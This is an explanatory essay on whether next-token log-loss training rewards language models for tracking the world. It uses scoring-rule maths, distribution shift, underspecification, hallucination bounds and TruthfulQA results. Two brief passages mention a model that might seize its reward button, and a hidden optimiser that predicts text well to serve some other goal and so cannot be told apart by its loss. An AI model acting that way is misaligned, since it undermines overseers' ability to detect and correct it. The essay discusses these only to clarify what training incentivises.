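# Does training on predictive accuracy reward a model for tracking the world beyond its training data?

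## What does a proper scoring rule reward, and what would it mean to track the world?

A scoring rule is a formula that takes the probability a forecaster gave each possible outcome, along with the outcome that happened, and returns a grade. Under a proper scoring rule, no forecast has a better expected grade than the true probabilities. The idea came out of meteorology. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Economists have since used such rules to draw out people's beliefs, and the forecasting sites Good Judgement Open and Metaculus use them to grade participants.

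Machine learning uses the same formulas as training losses, which a learning program tries to minimise. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, first learn by predicting text. The loss used at that stage, log loss, is a proper scoring rule, so expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are the true ones. But these are the probabilities of the process that produced the training data, not of the world itself, and the data leave out some situations and contain errors about others. Does training on predictive accuracy still reward a model for getting the world right where the data are missing or wrong?

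### Grading a forecast

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example of a scoring rule that fails because it rewards exaggeration. It pays a weather forecaster an amount equal to the probability she gave to whatever weather occurs. She believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. If she reports these probabilities, she earns 0.54 on average (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). If she claims to be certain of sun, she earns 0.7 on average.

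To say what a better rule would look like, some notation:

- y is the outcome, and P is the forecast, a probability for each possible outcome.
- S(P, y) is the penalty for forecasting P when y happens. Lower is better.
- Q is the distribution that the outcomes really follow, and S(P, Q) is the average penalty for forecasting P when they do.

The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so that no forecast beats the true distribution on average. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Many authors flip the sign and maximise the score instead, which is equivalent. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the guarantee also assumes that the forecast does not influence the outcome.

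Two strictly proper rules matter most here. For a yes-or-no event, let p be the reported probability of "yes", and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log loss = −ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

With more than two possible outcomes, log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

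Now suppose that the true chance of rain is 0.7. The expected log loss of two possible reports is:

Report 0.7: 0.7 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.3) = 0.611 nats

Report 0.9: 0.7 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.1) = 0.765 nats

The overconfident forecaster does better on rainy days, when the penalty falls from 0.357 to 0.105. On dry days the penalty rises from 1.204 to 2.303, and dry days are common enough that this increase outweighs the gain. The expected loss of a report p is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). Its slope, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is negative below p = 0.7 and positive above it, so no other report does better than 0.7.

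The difference between the two reports' expected losses, 0.154 nats, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the forecast from the truth. In general, this divergence is the sum over all outcomes of q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)), where q and p are the true and reported probabilities. It measures excess loss, which is how far a predictor's expected loss lies above the lowest achievable on the same distribution. The remaining 0.611 nats is the entropy of the weather, which is the expected loss of even a perfect report. Under the Brier score, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.21 and the overconfident one 0.25, and the excess is the squared error, (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04.

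Neyman interprets this excess both as what a forecaster loses by lying about a correct belief and as what she loses by honestly reporting a wrong one. The grade alone is not enough to tell whether she lied or was mistaken.

A "true probability" also depends on what the forecaster can see. Suppose a barometer sorts days into two equal groups, one with a 0.95 chance of rain and the other with a 0.45 chance. The overall chance is still 0.7, but a forecaster who reads the barometer and reports the matching probability has an average log loss of 0.443 nats, compared with 0.611 for one who always reports 0.7. So a proper rule rewards information as well as honesty, as long as the information is relevant to the outcomes being scored.

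All strictly proper scoring rules have the same best forecast, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that they can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. If the true chance of an event is 0.95, one forecaster might report 0.999 and another 0.85. The Brier score favours the first, whose expected score is 0.002 worse than the best possible, compared with 0.010 for the second. Log loss favours the second, whose excess is 0.051 nats compared with 0.148 for the first, because it heavily penalises near-certainty when the event doesn't happen. The choice of rule therefore matters for real models, since none is perfect.

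### Log loss on text

Developers apply log loss to text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each position in a training document, the model receives the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in its fixed vocabulary. Its loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A gradient update then shifts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss on a batch of these predictions, and training repeats this over the whole corpus.

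*When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) describes token prediction as classification over the vocabulary, with a loss that ignores how the tokens are related. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 incurs a loss of 1.61 nats, whether the other 0.8 goes to a close synonym or to gibberish.

A model's log losses on the tokens of a document add up to minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the whole document. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the expected loss is therefore lowest only when the model's next-token probabilities match those of the text distribution at every step. The paper also explains why log loss became the standard choice. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and a rule like the Brier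 score, applied to whole texts, needs the model's probability for every one of them, while log loss needs only the probability of the text that occurred. No other proper rule has this property, except for versions of log loss that are rescaled or have an added term that depends only on the outcome.

Applying the other rules token by token gets around this obstacle. Shao and colleagues did this while fine-tuning two existing language models, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, to follow instructions, and found that the models generated better text. The result is useful for engineering, but the best predictor under any strictly proper rule is still the one that matches the distribution of the text.

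### From the text to the world

Q has had two meanings so far. When Waghmare and Ziegel describe a forecasting tournament, Q is what the forecaster believes, and a proper rule gets her to reveal it. When they discuss estimation, Q is the distribution of the data, and minimising the score fits a model to it. Language model training belongs to the second case. Q does not stand for the world itself in either case. The rain example made this easy to miss because it stipulated the true chance and assumed that everybody could see whether it rained.

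*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (Jozdien, 2022) considers getting research help from a language model by describing a situation in a prompt and letting the model continue the text as it would probably run in a world where the description is true. This works only if the model has a good "world prior", meaning a sound sense of which states of the world are likely. Jozdien therefore asks whether a model that fully learned from the next-token loss would be modelling the world, or whether the distribution underlying text is "different in some fundamental way".

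The post builds on simulator theory, an account of language models by a writer known as Janus. It holds that log loss pushes a model towards the probabilistic rule that governs how text unfolds in its training distribution, which Janus compares to a law of physics. But Janus also noted that if the data cover only some of the conditions that could arise, many different rules may predict those data equally well and still make different predictions for the rest.

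Jozdien thought that a mismatch between text and world was probably not a large problem, since current models have it too and still contain the parts needed for useful work. Jozdien also argued that alignment research does not seem different enough in kind from mathematics problems for the mismatch to prevent models from doing only the former, and that inventive prompting should make up some of the difference. Jozdien allowed that this reasoning might fail for much stronger models, but thought it unlikely. The argument is somewhat persuasive about usefulness but weaker about accuracy, because a model can help with a great deal of research while repeating the errors of the texts it learned from.

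### Where the loss and the world can come apart

"The mismatch" covers several things. To separate them, suppose the rain forecaster is now a program that learns from a log of past days.

The log is finite, so the report with the lowest average loss on it can differ from the true chance. If eight of ten logged days were wet, that report is 0.8, even if the true chance is 0.7, and on future days it has an excess loss of 0.028 nats. A program with enough memory can do much worse by storing the outcome of each logged day and predicting it with certainty. Its loss on the log is zero, but the stored outcomes don't help it predict future days. Both errors come from the gap between a sample and the distribution behind it. Under suitable conditions this gap shrinks as the sample grows, and a standard way to measure it is to test on examples set aside at random. *Underspecification Presents Challenges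 for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test as giving a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the same distribution, but the contract does not extend to other distributions.

The log may also cover only the summer, in which case adding more summer days would improve the summer forecasts but not constrain the winter ones. Waghmare and Ziegel state a theorem that makes this precise. Under a strictly proper rule, expected loss is lowest if and only if the forecast matches the true chances in almost every situation, meaning that any exceptions have a total probability of zero under the data distribution. Winter has a probability of zero in this log. The set of situations with probability above zero is called the support of the distribution, and the theorem puts no condition on forecasts outside it. *Predicting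 is not Understanding* (2022) similarly argues that in machine learning generally, the training objective by definition underspecifies performance on other distributions, because it estimates error only on data like the training data.

It is not always obvious whether the training data covers a situation. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink was good evidence within that set of photographs, and the best predictor would have used it. But when the classifier helps to make the diagnosis in a clinic, nobody has marked the lesion yet. The photograph looks like many in the training set, but the situation is new, because the unmarked lesions in training were ones that a doctor had already looked at and was not worried about.

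Finally, the log may be wrong. Suppose it rains on 70% of days, but the rain gauge sticks and records one rainy day in ten as dry, so the log shows rain on 63%. The program computes its loss using the gauge reading as y, and the formula doesn't include whether it actually rained. A longer log, or one that covers the winter, wouldn't fix this if it came from the same gauge. The gap here is between the facts and the record, meaning whatever text, labels or readings stand in for the world in the data.

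The record a language model is scored against is writing, which includes fiction, jokes, propaganda and honest mistakes. Even a true sentence affects the loss only as a string of tokens that somebody wrote. Jozdien's question is mainly about this difference between what was written and what is true. Janus worries about situations missing from the training data, where rules that agree on the data can differ.

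We can then say that a model tracks the world on some question if the probabilities it gives, or that we can recover from its internal workings, match how likely the facts are given the information it has. Matching the sample is not enough, and matching the training distribution is enough only where that distribution agrees with the facts.

### What "incentive" can mean

The word "incentive" is also ambiguous. This causes little trouble with a human forecaster, because scoring-rule theory assumes she is rational and wants the lowest penalty, so she aims for whatever scores best under the rule. The theory makes no such assumption about a neural network, so three questions that share one answer for the forecaster can have different answers for the network.

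One is a ranking question, namely which of all possible predictors has the lowest expected loss. It is purely mathematical, so we can answer it without training anything. Every theorem mentioned so far answers this question.

Another question is what the gradient updates select for. Training starts from random parameters and makes a long series of small changes, each of which lowers the loss on some batch of examples. It may never reach the best predictor. When several predictors have the same loss, they rank equally, so which one training reaches depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one of several solutions that fit equally well. The network's design and the optimiser both contribute to that bias. Training is often described as selection among models, which is helpful up to a point, but *Models don't get reward* warns against taking this naively, as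 if training drew at random from all the starting points that happen to have a very small loss. Where training ends up depends on the path it takes, which a theorem about the minimum loss does not describe.

*Models don't get reward* stresses that a trained model may or may not be trying to maximise something, that any such aim comes only from training, and that the aim need not be reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues for the last point with the example of an AI that could seize the button that delivers its reward. Training strengthens the patterns of thought that came before past rewards. If those never included thoughts about controlling the button, training has given the AI no particular reason to want control of it.

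Both posts concern reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives a reward. Their point, applied to text prediction, is that the training program computes log loss in order to change the network. It does not follow that the network wants the loss to be low, or that it wants to be right about the world. To call an AI model's reports honest, Oesterheld and colleagues openly assume that the model has explicit beliefs for the reports to reflect.

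Jozdien treats the model's own aims as a separate problem too. He raises the possibility that a model is an optimiser with some other goal, and predicts text well because doing so serves that goal. As long as its predictions stayed good, its loss would be as low as that of a model with no goals, so nobody could distinguish the two by their loss alone.

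## What does the training loss say about situations the data does not contain?

Expected loss is an average over the training distribution. Each situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs there, so a situation that never occurs counts for nothing. Some notation:

- t(x) is the share of training examples in which the situation is x. For a language model, x is the text so far.
- d(x) is the predictor's excess loss in situation x.

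Excess loss in training = the sum of t(x) × d(x) over all x

If two predictors agree on the support, meaning every x with t(x) above zero, their sums are equal, even if one is right about everything outside the support and the other is wrong about all of it. As with the summer log, more data of the same kind can't separate them, and neither can a different proper scoring rule.

A trained network still gives forecasts for situations its training data does not contain. It uses the same parameters in every situation, so an update that improves its summer forecasts also changes its winter ones. If the data covers only summer, the loss doesn't measure whether the winter forecasts improved.

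### One day in ten thousand

Suppose that the chance of rain is 0.9 whenever the wind blows from the east. One program forecasts 0.9 on east-wind days and another forecasts 0.1, and they agree on all other days. On an east-wind day, the inaccurate program's expected log loss is higher by:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.76 nats

If the training data has no east-wind days, the programs have the same average training loss. If one day in 10,000 has an east wind, the accurate program's average loss is lower by 0.000176 nats. If people then use the programs in a place where half the days have an east wind, the difference is 0.88 nats, 5,000 times as large.

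To see how small 0.000176 nats is, suppose the chance of rain on all other days is 0.7 and a program forecasts 0.69. Correcting this forecast to 0.70 lowers its average loss by 0.000235 nats. A program that can make only one correction would therefore lower its training loss more by fixing the forecast that is off by one percentage point than by fixing the one that is off by eighty.

The average makes the evidence look weaker than it is, though. A log of a million days would contain about 100 with an east wind, and the accurate program's total loss over the log would be about 176 nats lower. That is overwhelming evidence for any learner that can treat east-wind days separately. Learners that have limited capacity, stop training early or see a shorter log may not learn the difference. A log of 10,000 days has a 37% chance of containing no east-wind days. People who choose between finished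 models by their test loss may also dismiss the difference, since a gap in the fourth decimal place is easy to put down to chance.

For language models, rare situations probably matter more than absent ones. Almost any string of words could turn up in a large enough collection of text, so it is hard to name a prompt whose probability is exactly zero. But if a kind of prompt is rare enough, getting it wrong hardly changes the average loss.

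### When low training loss carries over

There is also a positive result, which needs a limit on how much deployment differs from training. Let u(x) be the share of situation x in deployment, and suppose that no situation is more than W times as frequent there as in training, so that u(x) ≤ W × t(x). Then excess loss in deployment is at most W times excess loss in training. The proof takes two lines:

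Since d(x) is never negative, u(x) × d(x) ≤ W × t(x) × d(x) for every x.

Adding this up over all x, excess loss in deployment ≤ W × excess loss in training.

The proof requires a proper scoring rule, because otherwise d(x) could be negative. It also requires covariate shift, meaning that situations change in frequency while the chance of each outcome in a given situation stays the same. Otherwise, d(x) would stand for different quantities in the two sums. Finally, W must be finite, so every situation that occurs in deployment must also occur in training. "Training" here means the training distribution, so the bound gives no assurance about a predictor whose loss is near zero only because it memorised its sample.

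In the east-wind example, W is 5,000 and the bound is exact, since 5,000 × 0.000176 is 0.88. A predictor with no excess loss in training has none in deployment, as long as W is finite.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a related argument for models with adjustable parameters. If some setting of the parameters reproduces the true chances in every situation, that setting minimises expected log loss in each situation separately, so it also minimises the average under any mix of situations. Tian's example is linear regression. If the true relationship is linear, a line fitted to n examples from one distribution has a squared error on a second distribution that exceeds the unavoidable noise by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/n. This result depends heavily on the assumption of linearity. A line fitted to summer temperatures also gives predictions for winter temperatures, and those predictions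 are right if the same line holds in both seasons.

The W-fold bound is less useful for language models for two reasons. Developers can measure a model's loss on text but not its excess loss, because nobody knows the entropy of text. W can also be enormous when a situation is a whole passage. If each token of a 100-token prompt is 10% more likely in deployment than in training, given the tokens before it, the whole prompt is 1.1^100 times as likely, or about 14,000 times. But the bound is a worst case, which deployment loss reaches only if all the predictor's errors fall in the situations whose share grows W-fold.

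### Models that cannot match the truth

Many models can't give the right forecast in every situation at once, whatever their parameters. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. Suppose that it rains on 90% of days with a dark sky and 10% of days with a grey sky, but the design of a program forces its forecast for grey days to be half its forecast for dark ones. It can't report 0.9 and 0.1, and its best compromise depends on both the scoring rule and the mix of days in training:

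| Share of dark days in training | Best forecasts under log loss | Best forecasts under the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | dark 0.89, grey 0.45 | dark 0.88, grey 0.44 |
| 50% | dark 0.80, grey 0.40 | dark 0.76, grey 0.38 |
| 10% | dark 0.35, grey 0.18 | dark 0.42, grey 0.21 |

A program that could report any probability would do best with 0.9 and 0.1 in every row. In this example, the mix of days matters more than the scoring rule. A program trained where 90% of days are dark will forecast a 45% chance of rain on grey days. If people then use it where most days are grey, it will be badly wrong most of the time. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules also have different inductive biases when the sample is finite, even if the model can represent the truth.

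Misspecification is normal in behavioural game theory, where researchers fit models with few parameters to people's choices in experiments. In *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues examine how to compare such models. The textbook argument for using the likelihood of the data, which log loss measures, assumes that one of the candidate models is true. Propriety doesn't help much, since it only requires that a perfect forecast gets the best expected score. d'Eon and colleagues therefore propose that one forecast should also score better than another if it is at least as close to the truth on every outcome and closer on at least one. They recommend the squared difference between predicted and observed frequencies for evaluating models, though they accept scoring rules for training them.

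Their requirement deals with clear cases, but the middle row of the table isn't one. Log loss leads to the better forecast for dark days and the Brier score to the better forecast for grey days, so somebody has to decide which error matters more.

If the deployment mix is known, importance weighting can correct the training loss for it. Shimodaira (2000) proposed this method in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. It multiplies the loss on each training example by u(x)/t(x), the situation's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in training. Each situation then counts for t(x) × u(x)/t(x) = u(x), its share of deployment. With 90% dark days in training and 90% grey days in deployment, the weighted log loss is lowest at 0.35 and 0.18 instead of 0.89 and 0.45. A model that can match the truth everywhere doesn't need the weights,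 since its best forecasts are the same under any mix.

Importance weighting has practical problems. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* explains that estimating both frequencies and dividing them tends to work poorly, because each frequency is hard to estimate. Even correct weights can make a learner depend on very few examples. In the east-wind case, each east-wind day gets a weight of 5,000 and every other day a weight of about 0.5. A log of 100,000 days would contain about ten east-wind days, and those ten would carry half of the total weight. There is a 35% chance that all ten were wet, in which case the program with the lowest weighted loss is one that predicts rain with certainty whenever the wind is easterly. And if deployment contains situations that training lacks, calculating their weights would mean dividing by zero. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant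 Representations* (2019) describes such gaps as typical of many high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning.

### Learning about deployment without its outcomes

People often learn about deployment from unlabelled examples, such as photographs from a new hospital that no doctor has diagnosed yet. Domain adaptation is the problem of using labelled examples from one distribution to make predictions on another, often with the help of unlabelled examples from the new one.

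Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, ask which assumptions would guarantee that a model trained on one distribution does well on another. They consider covariate shift, similarity between the situations in the two distributions, and the existence of a single classifier, from a simple class known to the learner, that does well on both. They prove that no learning algorithm is guaranteed to succeed when only covariate shift and one of the other two assumptions hold.

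They show how similarity can mislead by placing points at equal intervals along a line. Training contains every other point, all labelled 0, and deployment contains the points in between, all labelled 1. The learner must choose a cut-off and label everything below it 1 and everything above it 0. If the spacing is fine enough, no stretch of the line holds a much larger share of one distribution than of the other, so the two distributions are nearly identical by this measure. Yet a cut-off that is perfect in training gets almost every deployment point wrong. The covariate shift assumption holds only trivially, because no point appears in both distributions.

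Ben-David and colleagues add that the problem remains even if every point has at least a tiny probability in both distributions. This is consistent with the W-fold bound, which applies when training covers everything in deployment, because the bound can be very loose. If the deployment points make up a millionth of training, W is about a million, and the bound allows nearly anything.

A simple case shows why a good joint classifier is not enough. Suppose all the training points are at the left end of the line with the label 1, and the deployment points are all at the right end. A cut-off in the middle and a cut-off at the far right both fit the training data perfectly. The middle one is correct if the deployment labels are all 0, and the far-right one is correct if they are all 1. A perfect classifier exists either way, but the learner can't tell which one it is without seeing a deployment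 label.

The same paper studies a form of reweighting that makes the labelled sample resemble the unlabelled one as closely as possible. It describes pairs of tasks that the learner can't tell apart, where this reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and badly damages it on the other. Weighting by the true ratios, however, still recovers the deployment average when W is finite and there is enough data.

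These are worst-case results, and Ben-David and colleagues accept that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines. The theorems only rule out a guarantee from those assumptions alone. However, the paper also points out that when there are far more possible situations than examples, the same situation hardly ever appears in both samples, so almost any set of labels is consistent with covariate shift. This applies well to text, because a few sentences into a document, a language model has often reached a passage that nobody has written before. To use what it learned elsewhere, it needs some further assumption about which passages have similar continuations.

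Better assumptions help, but learning can still require a lot of data. According to Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, the total number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible situations grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the distributions are related. The paper also finds that in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled ones from the target distribution, which are often much easier to collect.

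### Equal test scores, different models

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Some of these predictors may also do well in deployment, but the test score can't distinguish them from the rest. This differs from the surgical-ink problem, in which the best predictor on the training distribution had to use the ink.

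Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which the disease spreads and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infectious under the first pair and only 1.5% under the second.

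D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data. The predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the starting value of D, even though the model had the right causal structure, since the data had been generated from it. Epidemic forecasters narrow the range with outside evidence, such as studies of how the virus behaves in patients.

The paper also describes a theoretical result for simple neural networks with fixed random first layers. Two such networks can have indistinguishable error on the training distribution, but a small shift in the inputs, chosen to exploit one network's random layer, triples that network's error and barely affects the other's.

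To look for the same problem in practice, the researchers trained many copies of a model while varying choices that shouldn't matter. They found it in several fields:

- **Genetics.** They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, using different representatives from groups of genetic variants that nearly always occur together. The predictors performed similarly on British test data but varied much more on people whom the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.
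- **Photographs.** They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points.
- **Eye scans.** Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from training. When the researchers plotted the calibration of two copies (how well their stated probabilities matched actual frequencies), the curves were nearly identical for the familiar cameras and clearly different for the new one.
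- **Language.** They made 100 predictors of sentence similarity from BERT, an early language model, by varying the random seeds. Accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between the predictors' gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

The photograph experiment also shows that underspecification is only part of the problem. Average accuracy fell from 75.9% to 19.7% on the pixelated images, and the differences between copies were small compared with that fall, so choosing the best of the 50 would have recovered little of the lost accuracy. But changing the seed produces only some of the predictors that fit the data equally well, so the paper describes this as a conservative test. A different design or training method might produce predictors unlike any of the 50 copies.

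These experiments date from 2020, and the models were small by current standards. But D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in a larger image model first trained on a much bigger dataset. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. More data can rule out some of the competing solutions, but which of the rest a model learns still depends on inductive bias, perhaps including a preference for simplicity.

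### Facts that appear only once

A model can also lack information about situations inside the support. A person's birthday, for example, may have a small chance of appearing in web text but be missing from the sample a developer collected. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such gaps will lead base models, which are trained only to predict text, to state falsehoods even if the training text contains no errors.

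Their argument starts with a sorting task. Mix true statements from the training distribution with an equal number of random false ones, then try to tell them apart. Any language model can do this sorting if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/(number of possible false statements). Kalai and colleagues prove that:

Rate of false output ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of true statements / number of false ones) − δ

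Here δ measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it sorts as true and the total probability the training distribution gives them. If δ is not zero, scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down would reduce its log loss, so training tends to make δ small. Since birthdays follow no pattern, no model can reliably sort true birthdays from false ones for people missing from its data. A model with a small δ must therefore output some false birthdays.

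To estimate how much is missing, the paper uses an idea from Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of things that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next thing will be new. Let s be the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and let m be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With N training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

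Rate of false output ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, we should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The theorem is weaker than this summary when N is moderate. Even if δ is zero and s is 20%, it guarantees no minimum error rate at 10,000 examples, a minimum of about 8% at a million, and a minimum of about 18% at 100 million.

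The summary also leaves unclear whether the 20% is a share of people or of training examples. In the theorem, s is a share of training examples. If 20 people's birthdays appear once each and 80 people's appear ten times each, then 20% of the birthdays appear only once, but s is 20/820, or 2.4%. The error rate likewise gives more weight to questions that come up more often.

The theorem also assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the rest, that there is only one way to write it, and that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when facts have several phrasings, when the questions come from elsewhere or when the training text contains mistakes. But a model may get a fact right without having seen it if it can work it out from other facts.

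A model can make the best forecast its information allows and still generate false answers. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. Ignoring small seasonal differences in births, this is the best forecast it could make, and on this question it tracks the world in the sense defined earlier. But if it generates a date by drawing from those probabilities, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. It could answer "I don't know" instead, but log loss trains it to do so only as often as the training text does, which is rarely, because people who write down a birthday usually know it.

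Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that, under their assumptions, a model that matched the training distribution exactly would make no errors, though it would need a prohibitive amount of data. They also argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list, did arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but its δ would be large because its output would not resemble the training text.

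*Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, counted a statement as a fact if the document distribution could produce it. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated if and only if it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper defines errors separately from the training text but assumes that the text contains no errors.

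## When the training record is wrong, does the best predictor follow the record or the facts?

If the training text contains errors, the predictor with the lowest expected loss reproduces them, as often as they occur in each kind of text. Consider again the faulty rain gauge, which misses one wet day in ten and so logs rain on 63% of days instead of 70%. On this log, a program that always forecasts 0.70 has a higher expected loss than one that always forecasts 0.63. The difference is:

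0.63 × ln(0.63/0.70) + 0.37 × ln(0.37/0.30) = 0.011 nats

The forecast that is right about the weather loses to the forecast that is right about the gauge.

Written claims work the same way. Some notation:

- h is the chance that a claim is true, given everything the model has read so far.
- a is the chance that the writer asserts the claim if it is true.
- b is the chance that the writer asserts it if it is false.

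Best prediction that the text asserts the claim = h × a + (1 − h) × b

For the gauge, h is 0.7, a is 0.9 and b is 0, so the best prediction is 0.63. For a popular myth that the model has strong evidence against, h is close to 0, so the best prediction is close to b, the rate at which people writing on the subject repeat it.

Both a and b depend on who is writing. Suppose that 60% of forum posts about cracking your knuckles say it causes arthritis, but only 2% of medical reviews do. The best predictor then gives that claim a probability of 0.60 partway through a forum post, 0.02 partway through a medical review, and 0.31 if the text so far is equally likely to come from either. So a model that follows the record continues each document the way documents of that kind usually continue, rather than repeating the internet's average opinion everywhere.

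How often a model repeats a myth also depends on how it chooses an answer from these predictions. A model that samples from its probabilities will give a myth with a probability of 0.6 60% of the time, while one that always picks the most likely answer will give it every time.

### Imitative falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, looked for this effect in the language models of the time. They distinguished two causes of false answers. The first is that the model has not learned its training distribution well enough, as when OpenAI's GPT-3 gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. The second is that the false answer is likely on the training distribution, and they called such answers imitative falsehoods. Larger models fit their training text more closely, so they should make fewer mistakes of the first kind and produce more imitative falsehoods.

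To test this, the researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false about the real world, so "No comment" counted as truthful but not informative. Models always gave their most likely continuation, and the researchers judged the answers themselves. For comparison, one person with internet access answered 250 of the questions.

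| | Best model (largest GPT-3, with a prompt encouraging truthful answers) | Human participant |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 58% | 94% |
| True and informative answers | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative answers | 42% | 6% |

Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 described what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. In GPT-Neo/J, which is similar to GPT-3 but was trained on different data, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

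The choice of questions could also explain this trend. The researchers tried out some of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right. The remaining 437 questions would therefore lower that model's score whatever the cause of its errors. But they did no such filtering with GPT-Neo/J, and the trend appeared there too. Small models might also have scored well by being vague, since their answers were less informative. Larger models still did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vague answers weren't possible, but this is weak support because no model did significantly better than random guessing.

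The best evidence for imitation comes from control questions. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each original question, keeping its form but making it about ordinary trivia or common sense. Larger models answered these controls more truthfully, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models scored highly. Rewording the original questions made little difference. The problem therefore seems to be the subject matter rather than the phrasing, although the researchers accept that some other weakness related to meaning could be responsible.

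Different prompts changed how truthful the largest GPT-3 model's answers were, as we would expect if it adapts to the kind of text it seems to be continuing. But they did not significantly change the share of answers that were both true and informative. The prompt that encouraged truthful answers mostly replaced falsehoods with non-committal answers, so this result is not good evidence that the model had learned the right answers but was not giving them.

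An appendix to TruthfulQA covers four newer groups of models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, and WebGPT, which could use a web browser. They did better than the earlier models, but the best of them was still far below the human participant. All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, and developers now train assistants extensively on more than text prediction. TruthfulQA is therefore useful today mainly as a historical demonstration of how imitation works, not as an estimate of how often current assistants repeat myths.

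### Why the truth can still help

A predictor can benefit from working out the truth even if it shouldn't report it. Take a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely at the outset. Three sources answer it independently, each with a 70% chance of being right, and all three agree. The chance that they are right is:

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343/0.370 = 0.927

Now a fourth source of the same kind answers. It will agree with the others if all four are right or all four are wrong, so the chance that it agrees is:

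0.927 × 0.7 + 0.073 × 0.3 = 0.671

The text contains the fourth source's answer rather than the truth, so 0.671 is the forecast with the lowest expected loss, 0.634 nats. A program that ignored the first three sources and forecast 0.5 would have an expected loss of 0.693 nats. One that forecast 0.927, the probability that the first three sources are right, would have an expected loss of 0.913 nats. The gap between these two probabilities widens as more sources agree. If ten sources agree, the probability that they are right is 0.9998, but the probability that the next one agrees is still just under 0.7.

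In this calculation, the truth is a latent variable, meaning something the predictor doesn't observe but infers because doing so helps it predict what it does observe. If people could read this variable from inside the network, they would get a much better answer than the one the network outputs. But a good predictor doesn't have to contain such a variable, because a program could get 0.671 from a table of how often a fourth source agrees when three others do.

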